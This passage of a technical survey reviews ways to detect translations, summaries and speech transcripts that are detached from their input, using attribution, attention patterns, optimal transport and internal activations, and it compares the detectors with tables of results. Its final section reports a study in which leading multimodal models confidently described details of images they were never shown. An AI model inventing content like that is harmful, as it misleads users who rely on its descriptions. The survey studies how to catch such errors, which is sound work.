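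| Detector | English–Chinese, TED talks | German–English, EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of source contributions | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Same pattern, from attention weights | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on artificial errors | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| COMET-QE | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| LASER | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Translator's own probability | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The small network's performance depended mostly on the measures of the static pattern. Without them, its AUROC fell to 0.80 for English–Chinese and 0.77 for German–English. Removing the contributions of individual source tokens barely changed the AUROC.

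Xu and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R, a large multilingual model, to recognise hallucinations. It did well on the talks but no better than chance on the legal text. They attribute this to domain shift, since the legal text was further from the training data. The small network's performance fell much less. The two tests also differ in language, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shift, but it is some evidence that signals from inside the translator are more robust to domain shift than a classifier trained on artificial errors.

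The last row of the table matters even more for a warning system. The translator's own probability was useless on the talks and misleading on the legal text, although sequence log-probability had worked well on the familiar text of the annotated corpus. On the unfamiliar text, Xu and colleagues found low probabilities for some faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities for some detached outputs with common words. The two studies also selected their translations differently, so the shift may not be the only reason their results differ. But if it is the main reason, a detector based on confidence could fail under the shift it is meant to detect.

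The small network made mistakes too, missing some outputs in which the translator had mangled a long stretch of rare or unseen words. In one example, a clause about the condition of goods sent for exhibition ended with "in which you will be exclusive". Unfamiliar text is likely to contain many rare or unseen words.

Xu and colleagues also ran the detectors on 10,000 English news sentences, where detachment should be rare. Of the 20 translations that the small network scored as most suspicious, 45% were hallucinations. The figure was also 45% for XLM-R and 35% for LASER. The small network and LASER agreed on 9 detections, and 89% of those were hallucinations. For an operator who wants few false alarms, combining an internal signal with an outside model therefore looks better than using either alone.

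### How both results can hold

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. On the annotated corpus, source contribution worked well only for full detachment. The hallucinations that Xu and colleagues studied include repetitive outputs, for which source contribution did poorly on the annotated corpus too. Their annotators also counted any translation with large unrelated segments as detached, and many of these would probably count as strong rather than full detachment in the other study.

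The studies also induced detachment in different ways. Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues disturbed the part of the translation already written, and the source contribution fell. Xu and colleagues disturbed the source. A model translating a garbled sentence may rely repeatedly on the few tokens it recognises, which would keep the total source contribution high. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

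The annotated corpus may also favour the total because it contains so many copies of the "friendly staff" sentence, which a model can continue while using little of the source. Less formulaic outputs may not show the same drop.

Part of the difference may come from the measurements. Relevance propagation always gives the first word of an output a source contribution of 1, because there are no earlier output words that could contribute. The total at that position therefore can't show whether a translator has gone wrong there. When Xu and colleagues compared the three symptoms, they used at most the first 15 tokens of each output, where the source contribution is normally highest. The natural cases in the annotated corpus were scored with ALTI+ over the whole output.

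Neither study settles the matter, because neither applied both the total and the pattern to the same natural outputs with the same attribution method. Xu and colleagues compared the two only on altered sentences, and left the total out of their detector for natural cases. More recent evidence favours the pattern. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports that attention in hallucinated translations is concentrated and static from the first step. For now, an operator with access to the model would do well to monitor both.

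### Approximations and computing cost

An attribution score is an indirect estimate of what the model used. Relevance propagation replaces some of the network's calculations, such as the softmax, with simpler approximations. Voita and colleagues also tried giving equal weight to the units that lowered a score, but dropped this because the resulting maps of contributions did not look reasonable. That is a weak basis for choosing a rule, since the maps are meant to reveal behaviour that people might not expect.

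ALTI+ omits other parts of the network, including the final step that turns the decoder's numbers into word probabilities, so it explains how the decoder built up its internal state but not why one word got a higher probability than another. Ferrando and colleagues checked its cross-attention contributions against word matches that people had marked between source and translation. The error rate was 39%, compared with 48% for raw attention weights. But they acknowledge that an explanation can look right to people without being faithful to the model.

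This objection matters less for a detector than for an explanation. A detector only has to separate detached outputs from others, and human annotators can check whether it does. But it can become unreliable when conditions change, because source contribution varies with the languages, the direction of translation and the position in the sentence, even when nothing is wrong. If users of a multilingual system began to request more translations into Zulu, its average source contribution might fall only because it is normally lower in that direction. An operator would need to compare outputs with a baseline for the same direction and a similar length.

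Attribution also takes more computation than sequence log-probability. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* uses ALTI+ partly because relevance propagation needs more computation. To reduce the computation for relevance propagation, Xu and colleagues cut each source to 40 tokens and traced influence through only the last 10 words of the output. Running attribution on a random sample of outputs would also take less computation, and may be enough to notice a rise in detachment, though not to catch each case.

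### Translators built on language models

In a general-purpose language model, the source is one part of a prompt that may also contain instructions and example translations. The translation can therefore depend on these as well as on the source and the earlier words of the translation. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, extended ALTI to such models. They studied Llama-2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and Tower, a version of Llama-2 trained further on translation. Each prompt included five example translations.

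In one failure, Tower exactly copied the translation from the first example in its prompt, and the source contributed about a quarter as much as that example. Low source contribution detected full detachment in Tower with an AUROC of 0.97 for German to English and 0.89 for English to Russian. For Llama-2, the AUROC for English to Russian was 0.52, close to chance.

These figures are rough because they rest on 11, 10 and 23 detached outputs, which another language model labelled. The contrast probably arose because Tower's failures, unlike Llama-2's, were usually copies of an example, so their words came from elsewhere in the prompt. Low source contribution can also be harmless. In some correct translations, the models relied mostly on similar examples at first and on the source later.

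*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) used ALTI+ to examine a few Chinese-to-English translations by a language model. In the detached passages, either the source contributed less or the model relied heavily on particular words it had already written. Increasing the model's attention to the source made the translation follow the source again. The examples were selected, so they can't show how often the method would succeed.

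Computing requirements also limit this approach. Zaranis and colleagues had to leave out long prompts because attribution used too much memory, and they could not test models larger than 7 billion parameters. Today's strongest translation models are much larger, and customers usually can't access their internals.

More recent work on detecting detached translations from language models has mostly used other methods. Vasileva and Sim adapted the idea of source contribution by matching words, because they had no access to the translator's attention weights during evaluation. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* relies on an outside model, BLASER 2.0-QE. Such methods work with any translator but tend to be weakest in languages with little data, where detachment is most common.

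## Attention studies: abnormal attention to the source

Attribution takes extra computation, whereas a translation model already produces cross-attention weights as it generates text. These weights always add up to one, so the total can't drop, and researchers look for attention in unusual places instead.

### Attention to the end marker

Translation systems add a marker to the end of each source sentence. Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, reported that almost all the attention went to this marker when their French–English model hallucinated. For example, the model translated a French comment meaning "You got yourself a champion it seems!" as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!" The researchers saw a similar pattern when they ran the model on mismatched sentence pairs from its training data.

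They used the pattern to clean that data. After they filtered it by language and sentence length, the model still produced ten hallucinations on a test set of social media comments. They then removed another 0.5% of the sentence pairs based on their attention patterns, and all ten hallucinations disappeared, but the BLEU score fell from 39.6 to 38.7.

Raunak and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in memorised sentences, which were the most likely to fail when someone added a word. The last source token received 35% of the attention in these sentences, compared with 25% in randomly chosen ones. They took this as further evidence that memorisation and hallucination are linked. But length could explain part of the difference, because several of their memorised examples are very short. If attention were split evenly, the last token would receive 25% in a four-token sentence and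 10% in a ten-token one.

Guerreiro and colleagues tested two scores for this pattern on the annotated German–English corpus. One was the share of attention that went to the end marker, and almost all the translations it flagged were correct. The other, which Bérard and colleagues had used in their filtering, was the share of source tokens that the model ignored:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} a_{tj} < 0.2\right]$$

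Here $a_{tj}$ is the weight on source token $j$ when the model writes output token $t$. The score counts a source token as ignored if its weights sum to less than 0.2 over the whole output. This score was second only to sequence log-probability.

The two scores flag different translations because a model can neglect most of its source without attending to the end marker. In some of the translations with many ignored tokens, the attention went to punctuation. In others, it followed the source in order, but the translation was incomplete. The ignored-token score flags these incomplete translations because each output token has only one unit of attention to distribute. A three-token translation of a 20-token source has three units, so an even split would give each source token 0.15, and all 20 would count as ignored.

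Nearly all the hallucinations that this score found also had low sequence log-probability, so Guerreiro and colleagues recommend using the log-probability instead.

Heavy attention to the end marker can be harmless because a token's influence also depends on the encoder's list of numbers for that token, which the decoder multiplies by the attention weight. In NLLB, the multilingual model behind *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues found that most attention heads gave about 75% of their weight to the end marker, but the numbers in the marker's list were about ten times smaller than those of other tokens. A weight of 0.75 on the marker therefore has about as much effect as a weight of 0.075 on an ordinary token, which is less than the 0.25 left for the other tokens.

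### Distance from normal attention

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* measures how far a translation's attention is from a normal pattern, without specifying what an abnormal pattern looks like. It first averages the attention weights in the last decoder layer over all heads and all output tokens. The result, $\pi$, is the share of attention that each source token received over the whole translation.

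Optimal transport treats two distributions as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other. If $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount moved from position $i$ to position $j$, and $c(i,j)$ is the cost of moving one unit, the distance between distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ is

$$W(\mu, \nu) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, c(i,j)$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all the ways of turning $\mu$ into $\nu$.

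The first detector compares $\pi$ with uniform attention, in which every source token gets the same share. It charges 1 per unit for any move, whatever the distance, so the formula reduces to half the sum of the differences:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

For example, suppose the attention to four source tokens is (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). Making it uniform requires moving 0.20 from the first token to each of the other three, so the distance is 0.60. A high score means that a few tokens received most of the attention throughout the output. A sound translation usually scores lower, even if each step concentrates on one source token, because that token changes from step to step.

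The second detector compares $\pi$ with the attention in good translations by the same model, and its cost for moving attention is the number of positions moved. With this cost, the distance from (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) to uniform would be 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.20. If the 0.85 were on the second token instead, the distance would be 0.80, although the attention would be just as concentrated. Unlike the first detector, the second therefore depends on where the attention is.

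The researchers built the comparison set from the 250,000 translations of familiar text that COMET scored highest. For each new translation, the detector selects up to 1,000 of these whose length is within 10% of the new one's, and averages the four smallest distances between the new translation and the selected ones. A translation therefore gets a high score only if its attention is unlike even its closest matches. Filtering the comparison set by quality raised the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.84, so an operator could build the set from ordinary output on familiar text, without human translations.

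A third detector combines the two distances. It uses the distance from uniform attention if that distance is higher than it is for 99.9% of good translations, and otherwise uses the distance from good translations.

### Results by type of detachment

The AUROCs on the annotated German–English corpus were:

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
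| Ignored source tokens | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Distance from uniform | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Distance from good translations | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Combination | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| CometKiwi | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

CometKiwi is a newer version of COMET-QE whose training data included some hallucinations. The combination matched CometKiwi without using any outside model, but LaBSE scored higher, at 0.92. When set to catch 90% of hallucinations, the combination also flagged 48% of the other translations, compared with 59% for sequence log-probability and 27% for LaBSE.

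The combination's advantage over sequence log-probability comes almost entirely from oscillatory outputs, and output length explains part of it. A repetitive translation is often too long for its source, so the detector compares it with translations of longer sentences. When the researchers ignored length in choosing the comparison set, the AUROC for all three types fell from 0.84 to 0.81. A simple check on the ratio of output length to source length might therefore catch some of the same cases.

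The combination missed mild repetitions, such as "unmistakable in design and design". It also missed outputs that copied the German source word for word, which the annotators had labelled fully detached. Attention in these copies followed the source in order because a copy depends completely on its source. Software that compares the two texts can catch them easily.

The researchers repeated the test on translations from Romanian and Nepali into English, counting a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators gave it the lowest possible quality score. Almost all of the 237 Romanian hallucinations were fully detached, and the distance from uniform detected them with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.92 for sequence log-probability.

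Almost all of the 30 Nepali cases were oscillatory. The combination scored 0.90 on these cases, but ignored source tokens scored 0.29 and sequence log-probability 0.26, both much worse than guessing. The model assigned higher probability to its repetitive outputs than to most others, probably because a phrase is easy to predict once it has started to repeat. An operator who relied only on low confidence to find failures would have ranked these outputs as safer than most.

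The second detector might also respond directly to unfamiliar input, because an unusual sentence could produce unusual attention even if the translation is right. These experiments don't show whether it does.

### Failure on another model

The method did not work well on NLLB. Dale and colleagues tested several versions on the 18 translation directions in *HalOmi*, and the average scores for detecting hallucinations were between 0.49 and 0.55, close to chance. *OTTAWA* reports the combination's scores by direction, which range from 0.36 (English to Arabic) to 0.65 (German to English). A coding mistake is unlikely to explain the low scores, since Dale and colleagues came within two points of the published scores on the original corpus.

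Dale and colleagues suspected that the large weight on the end marker was hiding the useful differences, but when they removed the marker and rescaled the other weights, the best score was still 0.55. The decoding settings may also have contributed to the low score. They did not allow NLLB to repeat any sequence of four tokens, which would have prevented many of the oscillatory outputs that the method detects best.

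The same method was useful for detecting omissions, scoring 0.71, whereas sequence log-probability was close to guessing. If the model leaves out part of the source sentence, that part probably receives little attention. An alarm from this detector on NLLB would therefore be better evidence of missing content than of invented content.

*OTTAWA* shows that optimal transport itself was not the problem. It uses optimal transport to match the words of the source and the output by meaning, with an extra "null" word for those that have no counterpart. On the same translations, its average score for hallucinations was 0.79 overall, 0.91 for languages with plenty of data and 0.67 for those with little. Other outside models have the same weakness in languages with little data.

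### Attention as an explanation

Many researchers doubt that attention weights explain a model's predictions. The weights don't show the size of each token's vector or how the encoder has mixed the source tokens, so attention to a full stop can bring in information from the rest of the sentence. The decoder may then use little of what it takes in. Attribution methods account for the mixing and the vector sizes. In the NLLB results, one of these methods, source contribution, scored 0.74 on the translations for which the attention method was close to guessing.

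A detector can still work if unusual attention merely accompanies detachment, as it did in the German–English model. But that association may depend on how a particular model learned to use tokens such as the end marker. Operators would need to check for it in annotated outputs from their own model, and check again after retraining.

Attention methods also apply outside translation. Many speech recognition systems still have cross-attention, and researchers have trained classifiers on it to find detached transcripts.

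### Attention layer by layer

The 2022 detectors used only the last of the German–English model's six decoder layers. In June 2026, *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* examined all six on the same corpus. It measured attention's distance from uniform at every output step and then averaged the results. Both this score and the comparison with good translations used distance between positions as the ground metric.

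The paper's methods section appears to be mistaken in stating that low concentration, meaning attention close to uniform, indicates a hallucination. In its results, concentration averaged 0.296 for hallucinations and 0.249 for correct translations, and its discussion also attributes hallucination to unusually concentrated attention. The 2022 paper interprets high scores in the same way.

The study adds a detector called routing consistency. At each step it records which source token received the most attention, then calculates the entropy of these choices over the output. If the same token receives the most attention at every step, the entropy is zero. In the third layer, the entropy averaged 1.77 for correct translations, the same as if the choices were split evenly among about six tokens. For fully detached outputs, it was close to zero in every layer.

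Averaged over all six layers, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Routing consistency | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| Distance from good translations | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |

Fully detached outputs are again easy to detect, but the first two detectors perform close to chance on repetitive ones. Attention in hallucinations also moved less from one step to the next, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding about static source contributions.

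For full detachment, the distance from uniform had an AUROC above 0.93 in the second to fifth layers, but only 0.58 in the first and 0.75 in the last. In the last layer, it did worse than chance on the other types, with AUROCs of 0.46 for strong detachment and 0.37 for repetitions. According to the paper, this is because attention in this layer is always concentrated, whatever the quality of the translation.

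However, the 2022 detector scored 0.96, 0.72 and 0.70 for the three types using the last layer alone. The difference probably comes from the calculation. Suppose a layer puts all its attention on one of four source tokens at each step. The 2022 method averages the steps before measuring the distance from uniform attention, so a layer that visits each token once scores zero and one that stays on the second token scores 0.75. The 2026 method measures each step separately and gives 1.25 and 1.00, which makes the stuck layer look more normal than the one that covers the whole sentence. A monitor should therefore average the attention across steps before measuring its concentration, or track its movement separately.

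In correct translations, attention typically moved around the source during the first quarter of the output and then settled. In hallucinations, this early movement was absent, and the average difference was visible from the first step. A system could therefore in principle stop a detached output early, but the study did not measure how accurately the first few steps identify individual cases. Many of the fully detached outputs in the corpus are repeats of one another, so the average may largely reflect how the model produces a few stock sentences.

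### From translation to summarisation

The same study tested whether abnormal attention could reveal unfaithful summaries, which contain claims that the source article does not support. It used T5-base, an encoder–decoder model, and 558 summaries from each of two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The study scored the detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of faithful summaries it passes and the percentage of unfaithful ones it catches, so guessing would score 50%.

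| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| Attention, Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| MiniCheck, trained to check claims | 69.9% | 74.3% |

Even these modest results for attention are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the detector's threshold on the same summaries they used to test it. Only about 57 of the CNN/DailyMail summaries were unfaithful, so few that a score that carried no information would reach about 54% on average if someone picked its best threshold afterwards. A classifier trained on attention measurements from CNN/DailyMail scored 44.2% on XSum, below chance.

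The paper explains the gap by distinguishing between ignoring a source and misusing it. The translation model apparently ignored a sentence about opening the windows and breathing deeply when it wrote about friendly staff. A summariser more often finds the relevant words but misstates them. For example, it might write that a company created 200 jobs in Leeds when the article said the company had cut them. The summariser may still have attended to "cut", "200" and "Leeds" at the right moments, in which case its attention would look the same as for a correct summary.

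The translation results fit this explanation, since the distance from uniform was much less accurate at detecting strongly detached outputs, which keep some of the source. But the study did not sort the unfaithful summaries by type of error, so it could not test the explanation more directly by checking whether attention detects the summaries that ignored the article.

The distinction limits what an attention monitor can reveal about a hidden shift. If a news summariser began to receive legal contracts, it might attend to the right clauses but misread them because legal terms have unfamiliar meanings. Its wrong summaries would still depend on the contracts, and its attention could look normal. To catch such errors, an operator would need a checker that compares each summary's claims with the source and works on contracts as well as news.

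## Tests with empty, absent or irrelevant input in speech and vision

Testing attention on summaries required someone to judge whether each summary was faithful to its article. Removing the source avoids that judgement. If a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is blank, and if a model is asked about an X-ray it wasn't given, no correct answer can describe the image. Any specific content in the output is therefore detached from the input, and a program can count such outputs without annotators or reference texts. However, a model may respond differently to silence than to an unfamiliar accent.

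### Transcripts of recordings without speech

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, has an encoder and a decoder like the translation models, but its encoder takes in audio. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings from the internet. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave the large-v3 version 301,317 clips of noise, animals, machines and silence, after removing any whose labels suggested speech, singing or music. Whisper produced words for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%.

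"Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. The ten most common outputs accounted for more than half. Many of these phrases, including subtitle credits, are typical of online videos, which fits the theory that a model falls back on what was common in its training data. But the fallback varied widely, and about a third of the outputs appeared only once.

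Some of the outputs did depend on the audio. "Meow" was among the most common, and animal sounds often produced words such as "woof". If the clip contained a cat, "meow" was an error for a speech transcriber, but it was not detached from the input.

Clip length strongly affected how often Whisper produced words. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 of the sounds to fixed lengths, and Whisper produced words for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the thirty-second clips. Fewer than a third of these outputs matched Whisper's output for the same sound at its original length. A change in the software that splits recordings into clips could therefore raise the rate of detached transcripts even if the speakers and subjects stay the same.

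Noise also causes errors in transcripts of recordings that contain speech. The researchers took 80 spoken sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after them. With one second of added sound, 0.3% of the transcripts contained a known stock phrase or a repeated passage. With 30 seconds, 44.5% did, and most of these were repetitions. An audit of Whisper on recorded speech also linked invented text to long pauses.

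Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, found that the same version of Whisper produced output for 99.97% of 8,732 short clips of city noise. More than half of the outputs were just the word "so". They counted any output that was not empty, whereas Barański and colleagues ignored outputs that contained only punctuation or other symbols. The rate therefore depends heavily on the clips and the counting rule, and an operator should compare it only with earlier results from the same test.

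A recogniser that uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC) produced text for only 13.5% of the same clips. It predicts the text for each slice of audio without taking its own earlier words as input, so it can't continue a stock phrase as a decoder can. The gap fits the theory of how decoders detach from their input, but the two models also had different training data, which may explain part of the gap.

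Wang and colleagues traced much of Whisper's hallucination to three of the 20 attention heads in each decoder layer. Switching these off reduced the hallucination rate to 24% but raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 2.1% to 3.6%. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the correct transcript. Retraining only the three heads on noise with blank transcripts worked better, giving a hallucination rate of 15.5% and a word error rate of 2.2%. Retraining the whole decoder this way almost eliminated hallucinations but raised the word error rate on real speech to 100%. A model that no longer transcribes anything would pass a test on empty input, so researchers also need to test it on speech.

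A simpler remedy for silence and noise is to remove passages without speech before transcription. When Barański and colleagues did this with a separate program, the share of transcripts with stock phrases or repetitions fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. Most of the remaining detached transcripts should then come from real speech that the model handles badly, and these are more relevant to hidden shift.

### Hallucination rate and the size of the shift

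In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested whether speech recognition models hallucinate more as speech becomes less familiar. They ran about 20 models on 13 collections of recordings, with up to 1,000 clips from each. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, compared every transcript with the correct one and labelled it as a hallucination, another kind of error or no error.

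They treated audiobooks as the familiar material, because most current models transcribe them more accurately than people do. To measure how far another collection was from the audiobooks, they compared average activations:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|\,\mathbb{E}[h_l^{s}]-\mathbb{E}[h_l^{t}]\,\right\|_2^2$$

Here $h_l^s$ and $h_l^t$ are the activations in layer $l$ for the audiobooks and for the other collection, and $L$ is the number of layers. For example, if the two units in a layer have average activations of (1, 2) on audiobooks and (4, 6) on recordings of meetings, the layer adds 3² + 4² = 25 to the sum.

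The increase in hallucination rate correlated with this distance at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The table gives hallucination rates for three of the models: the original large version of Whisper, the smallest version of Whisper, and wav2vec2, which has an encoder but no decoder.

| Recordings | Whisper large | Whisper tiny | wav2vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
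| Company earnings calls | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Speakers with many accents | 2.5% | 50.6% | 10.3% |
| Mock medical consultations | 5.7% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Meetings | 12.9% | 26.3% | 22.7% |
| Court proceedings | 14.8% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| Smartphone recordings at home | 15.8% | 41.9% | 18.6% |
| Simulated air traffic control | 18.5% | 63.9% | 19.6% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that detachment increases with the size of a shift. The hallucination rate also stayed low where a model still worked well. Whisper large hallucinated little on earnings calls, where its word error rate was only 3.7%, compared with 3.0% on audiobooks, so a monitor would have had little to warn about.

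Measuring hallucinations can also show differences between datasets that the word error rate does not. Whisper large had similar word error rates on the court recordings (18.6%) and the medical consultations (20.0%), but it hallucinated more than twice as often on the court recordings.

The hallucination rate depends on the model as well as the type of recording. The two versions of Whisper were trained on the same data, but the small one hallucinated on half of the accented clips and the large one on 2.5%. A larger model can handle a wider range of inputs competently even if it learned from the same examples.

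The speech study's main weakness is that it measured distance from audiobooks, not from the models' training data. Recordings of meetings and air traffic control differ from audiobooks, but they are also harder to transcribe because of background noise and hurried speech. Müller and colleagues separated unfamiliarity from difficulty by training a second translation model on every kind of text, but the speech study has no such control.

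Atwany and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by altering 1,000 clips while keeping the words and speakers the same. Small changes in pitch or speed increased the hallucination rate of Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T by roughly 242%, and faint white noise increased it by roughly 142%. These changes could also make speech harder to recognise, but a pitch shift of at most two semitones should make little difference to a human listener.

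The labels are another weakness. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of transcripts, while two humans agreed on 71%. It was also instructed to count serious contradictions, such as a transcript that names the wrong medicine, as hallucinations. In one example, a model transcribed "probably I had asthma" as "What about Erasmus?" GPT-4o mini and the human annotators both labelled this a hallucination, but "Erasmus" sounds enough like "asthma" to suggest that the model used the audio.

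Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, gave GPT-4o mini a similar task on transcripts with human labels. The model found 63% of the hallucinations, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged were hallucinations. If it wrongly flags more transcripts when they contain more ordinary errors, the correlation of 0.91 partly reflects those errors. In fact, the word error rate correlated with the distance almost as strongly as the hallucination rate did.

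### Detectors inside speech models

Whisper's built-in filter for passages without speech discards a passage by default if the model gives a "no speech" marker a probability above 0.6 and the transcript's average log-probability is below −1. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that this filter would let through 96% of the city-noise clips. The model often gave hallucinated transcripts a high probability and often gave the "no speech" marker a low one.

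Whisper's activations differ between speech and noise, even when it transcribes both confidently. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) collected 400 clips of speech and 400 without speech, focusing on sounds that Whisper turned into coherent words. A linear classifier using activations from any single decoder layer between 10 and 28, out of 32, separated the two groups with 100% accuracy.

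That result probably overstates what a monitor could achieve. The classifier used activations from the end of each transcript, so it may have recognised stock phrases such as "thanks for watching". The speech and the noise also came from different collections, which may differ in recording quality. Distinguishing speech from noise is also easier than finding invented words in a transcript of real speech.

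Jasiński and colleagues attempted the harder task, using 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts of earnings-call recordings. Annotators had marked 24% of the transcripts as hallucinations. The researchers trained a small network to detect these from the decoder's activations during transcription. On new recordings, the network had an AUROC of 0.85 and found 67% of the hallucinations, and 58% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 62%, compared with 24% for a classifier based on Whisper's own confidence measures.

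Combining this network with a text classifier raised the AUROC to 0.90. But the text classifier compares each transcript with the correct one, so the combination can't run in live use. Without the features that need a correct transcript, the text classifier's F1 score fell from 63% to 38%.

Other studies tested detectors on new kinds of audio. Aparin and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict which clips without speech would pass Whisper's filter. The classifiers used either activations from the encoder or the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at a time. For Whisper large-v3, classifiers using the autoencoder's output and trained on one collection of background noise had an average AUROC of 0.76 on other clips from that collection, but only 0.59 on a collection of varied sounds.

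Classifiers trained on more varied data did better. On city-noise clips, which none of the classifiers had seen in training, the AUROC was 0.64 after training on 930 clips of noise and 0.87 after training on about 62,000 clips from three collections. Part of the gain may come from the larger number of clips rather than their variety.

Aparin and colleagues also adjusted some of the autoencoder's components to suppress hallucinations, which reduced the share of clips passing the filter from 87% to 27%. On Chinese speech, however, the character error rate rose from around 10% to between 60% and 66%. They suggest this happened partly because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech. An operator who checked the change only on English would have missed this new failure.

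*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) studied two language models that accept audio, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. It measured how the models divided attention between the audio and the words already written, how spread out that attention was, and how much it changed from one word to the next. In the paper's example of a hallucination, attention stayed near the start of the recording, much like the static attention in detached translations.

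They trained classifiers on these measurements from European Parliament recordings, then tested them on other parliamentary recordings and on noisy phone calls. The table compares the classifiers with mean entropy, which measures a model's average uncertainty about the next token. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, a measure on which a random detector scores about the same as the base rate:

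| Detector | Parliament | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, attention | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2-Audio, mean entropy | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Voxtral-3B, attention | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Voxtral-3B, mean entropy | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Base rate for Qwen2-Audio | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Base rate for Voxtral-3B | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The attention classifiers did better on familiar recordings and worse on phone calls. Waldendorf and colleagues take Qwen2-Audio's similar scores on the two sets as evidence that its attention remains informative after the shift. But hallucinations were about seven times as common in the phone calls, so a similar score there suggests that the detector is worse at separating good transcripts from bad ones. Using fewer attention heads raised Voxtral-3B's score on phone calls to 0.64.

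Uncertainty may look better on the phone calls partly because of how the transcripts were labelled. Waldendorf and colleagues labelled most of them automatically, by adding the word error rate to a measure of changed meaning. Noisy speech raises both the number of ordinary mistakes and the model's uncertainty, so mean entropy may have been detecting these mistakes as well as invented text.

The alarm rate changed even more than accuracy did. With the threshold set on parliamentary recordings, the classifier for Qwen2-Audio flagged 3.6% of them but 76% of the phone calls, of which 21% were hallucinations. It had become nearly useless for finding bad transcripts, but an operator would certainly have noticed that something had changed.

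The same classifiers flagged 84% to 90% of the outputs when the researchers used them on speech translation, although only the worst 5% counted as hallucinations. A sudden rise in flagged outputs can therefore mean that the detector is outside the conditions it was trained for, and an operator would have to inspect some outputs to find out whether the model is failing too.

### Correct words that depend little on the audio

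Individual words often depend very little on their source, although detectors based on source dependence assume that good outputs depend on it. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the sound of one word at a time with silence and measured how much less probable the correct word became. This measure is the log-ratio from the theory section, averaged over the word's tokens and with only part of the source removed. They classed a word as weakly dependent if its sound made its tokens, on average, no more than twice as probable.

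In six speech recognition systems, between 33% and 49% of the correctly transcribed single words were only weakly dependent on the audio. The models still transcribed about 80% of the least dependent fifth of the tested words and phrases when their sound was removed, but only about 1% of the most dependent fifth. Accuracy did not indicate how common weak dependence was, and the system with the lowest word error rate had the second-highest share of such words.

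These words may still have depended on the rest of the recording. A listener who hears "the United States of" can supply "America". But a detector that flagged every weakly dependent word would flag at least a third of the correct ones, so a detector needs to measure how much whole outputs depend on the input and compare that with a normal level. The method can't be used for live monitoring because it requires the correct transcript and the timing of each word.

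### Answers about images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to leading models without any image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions mirages.

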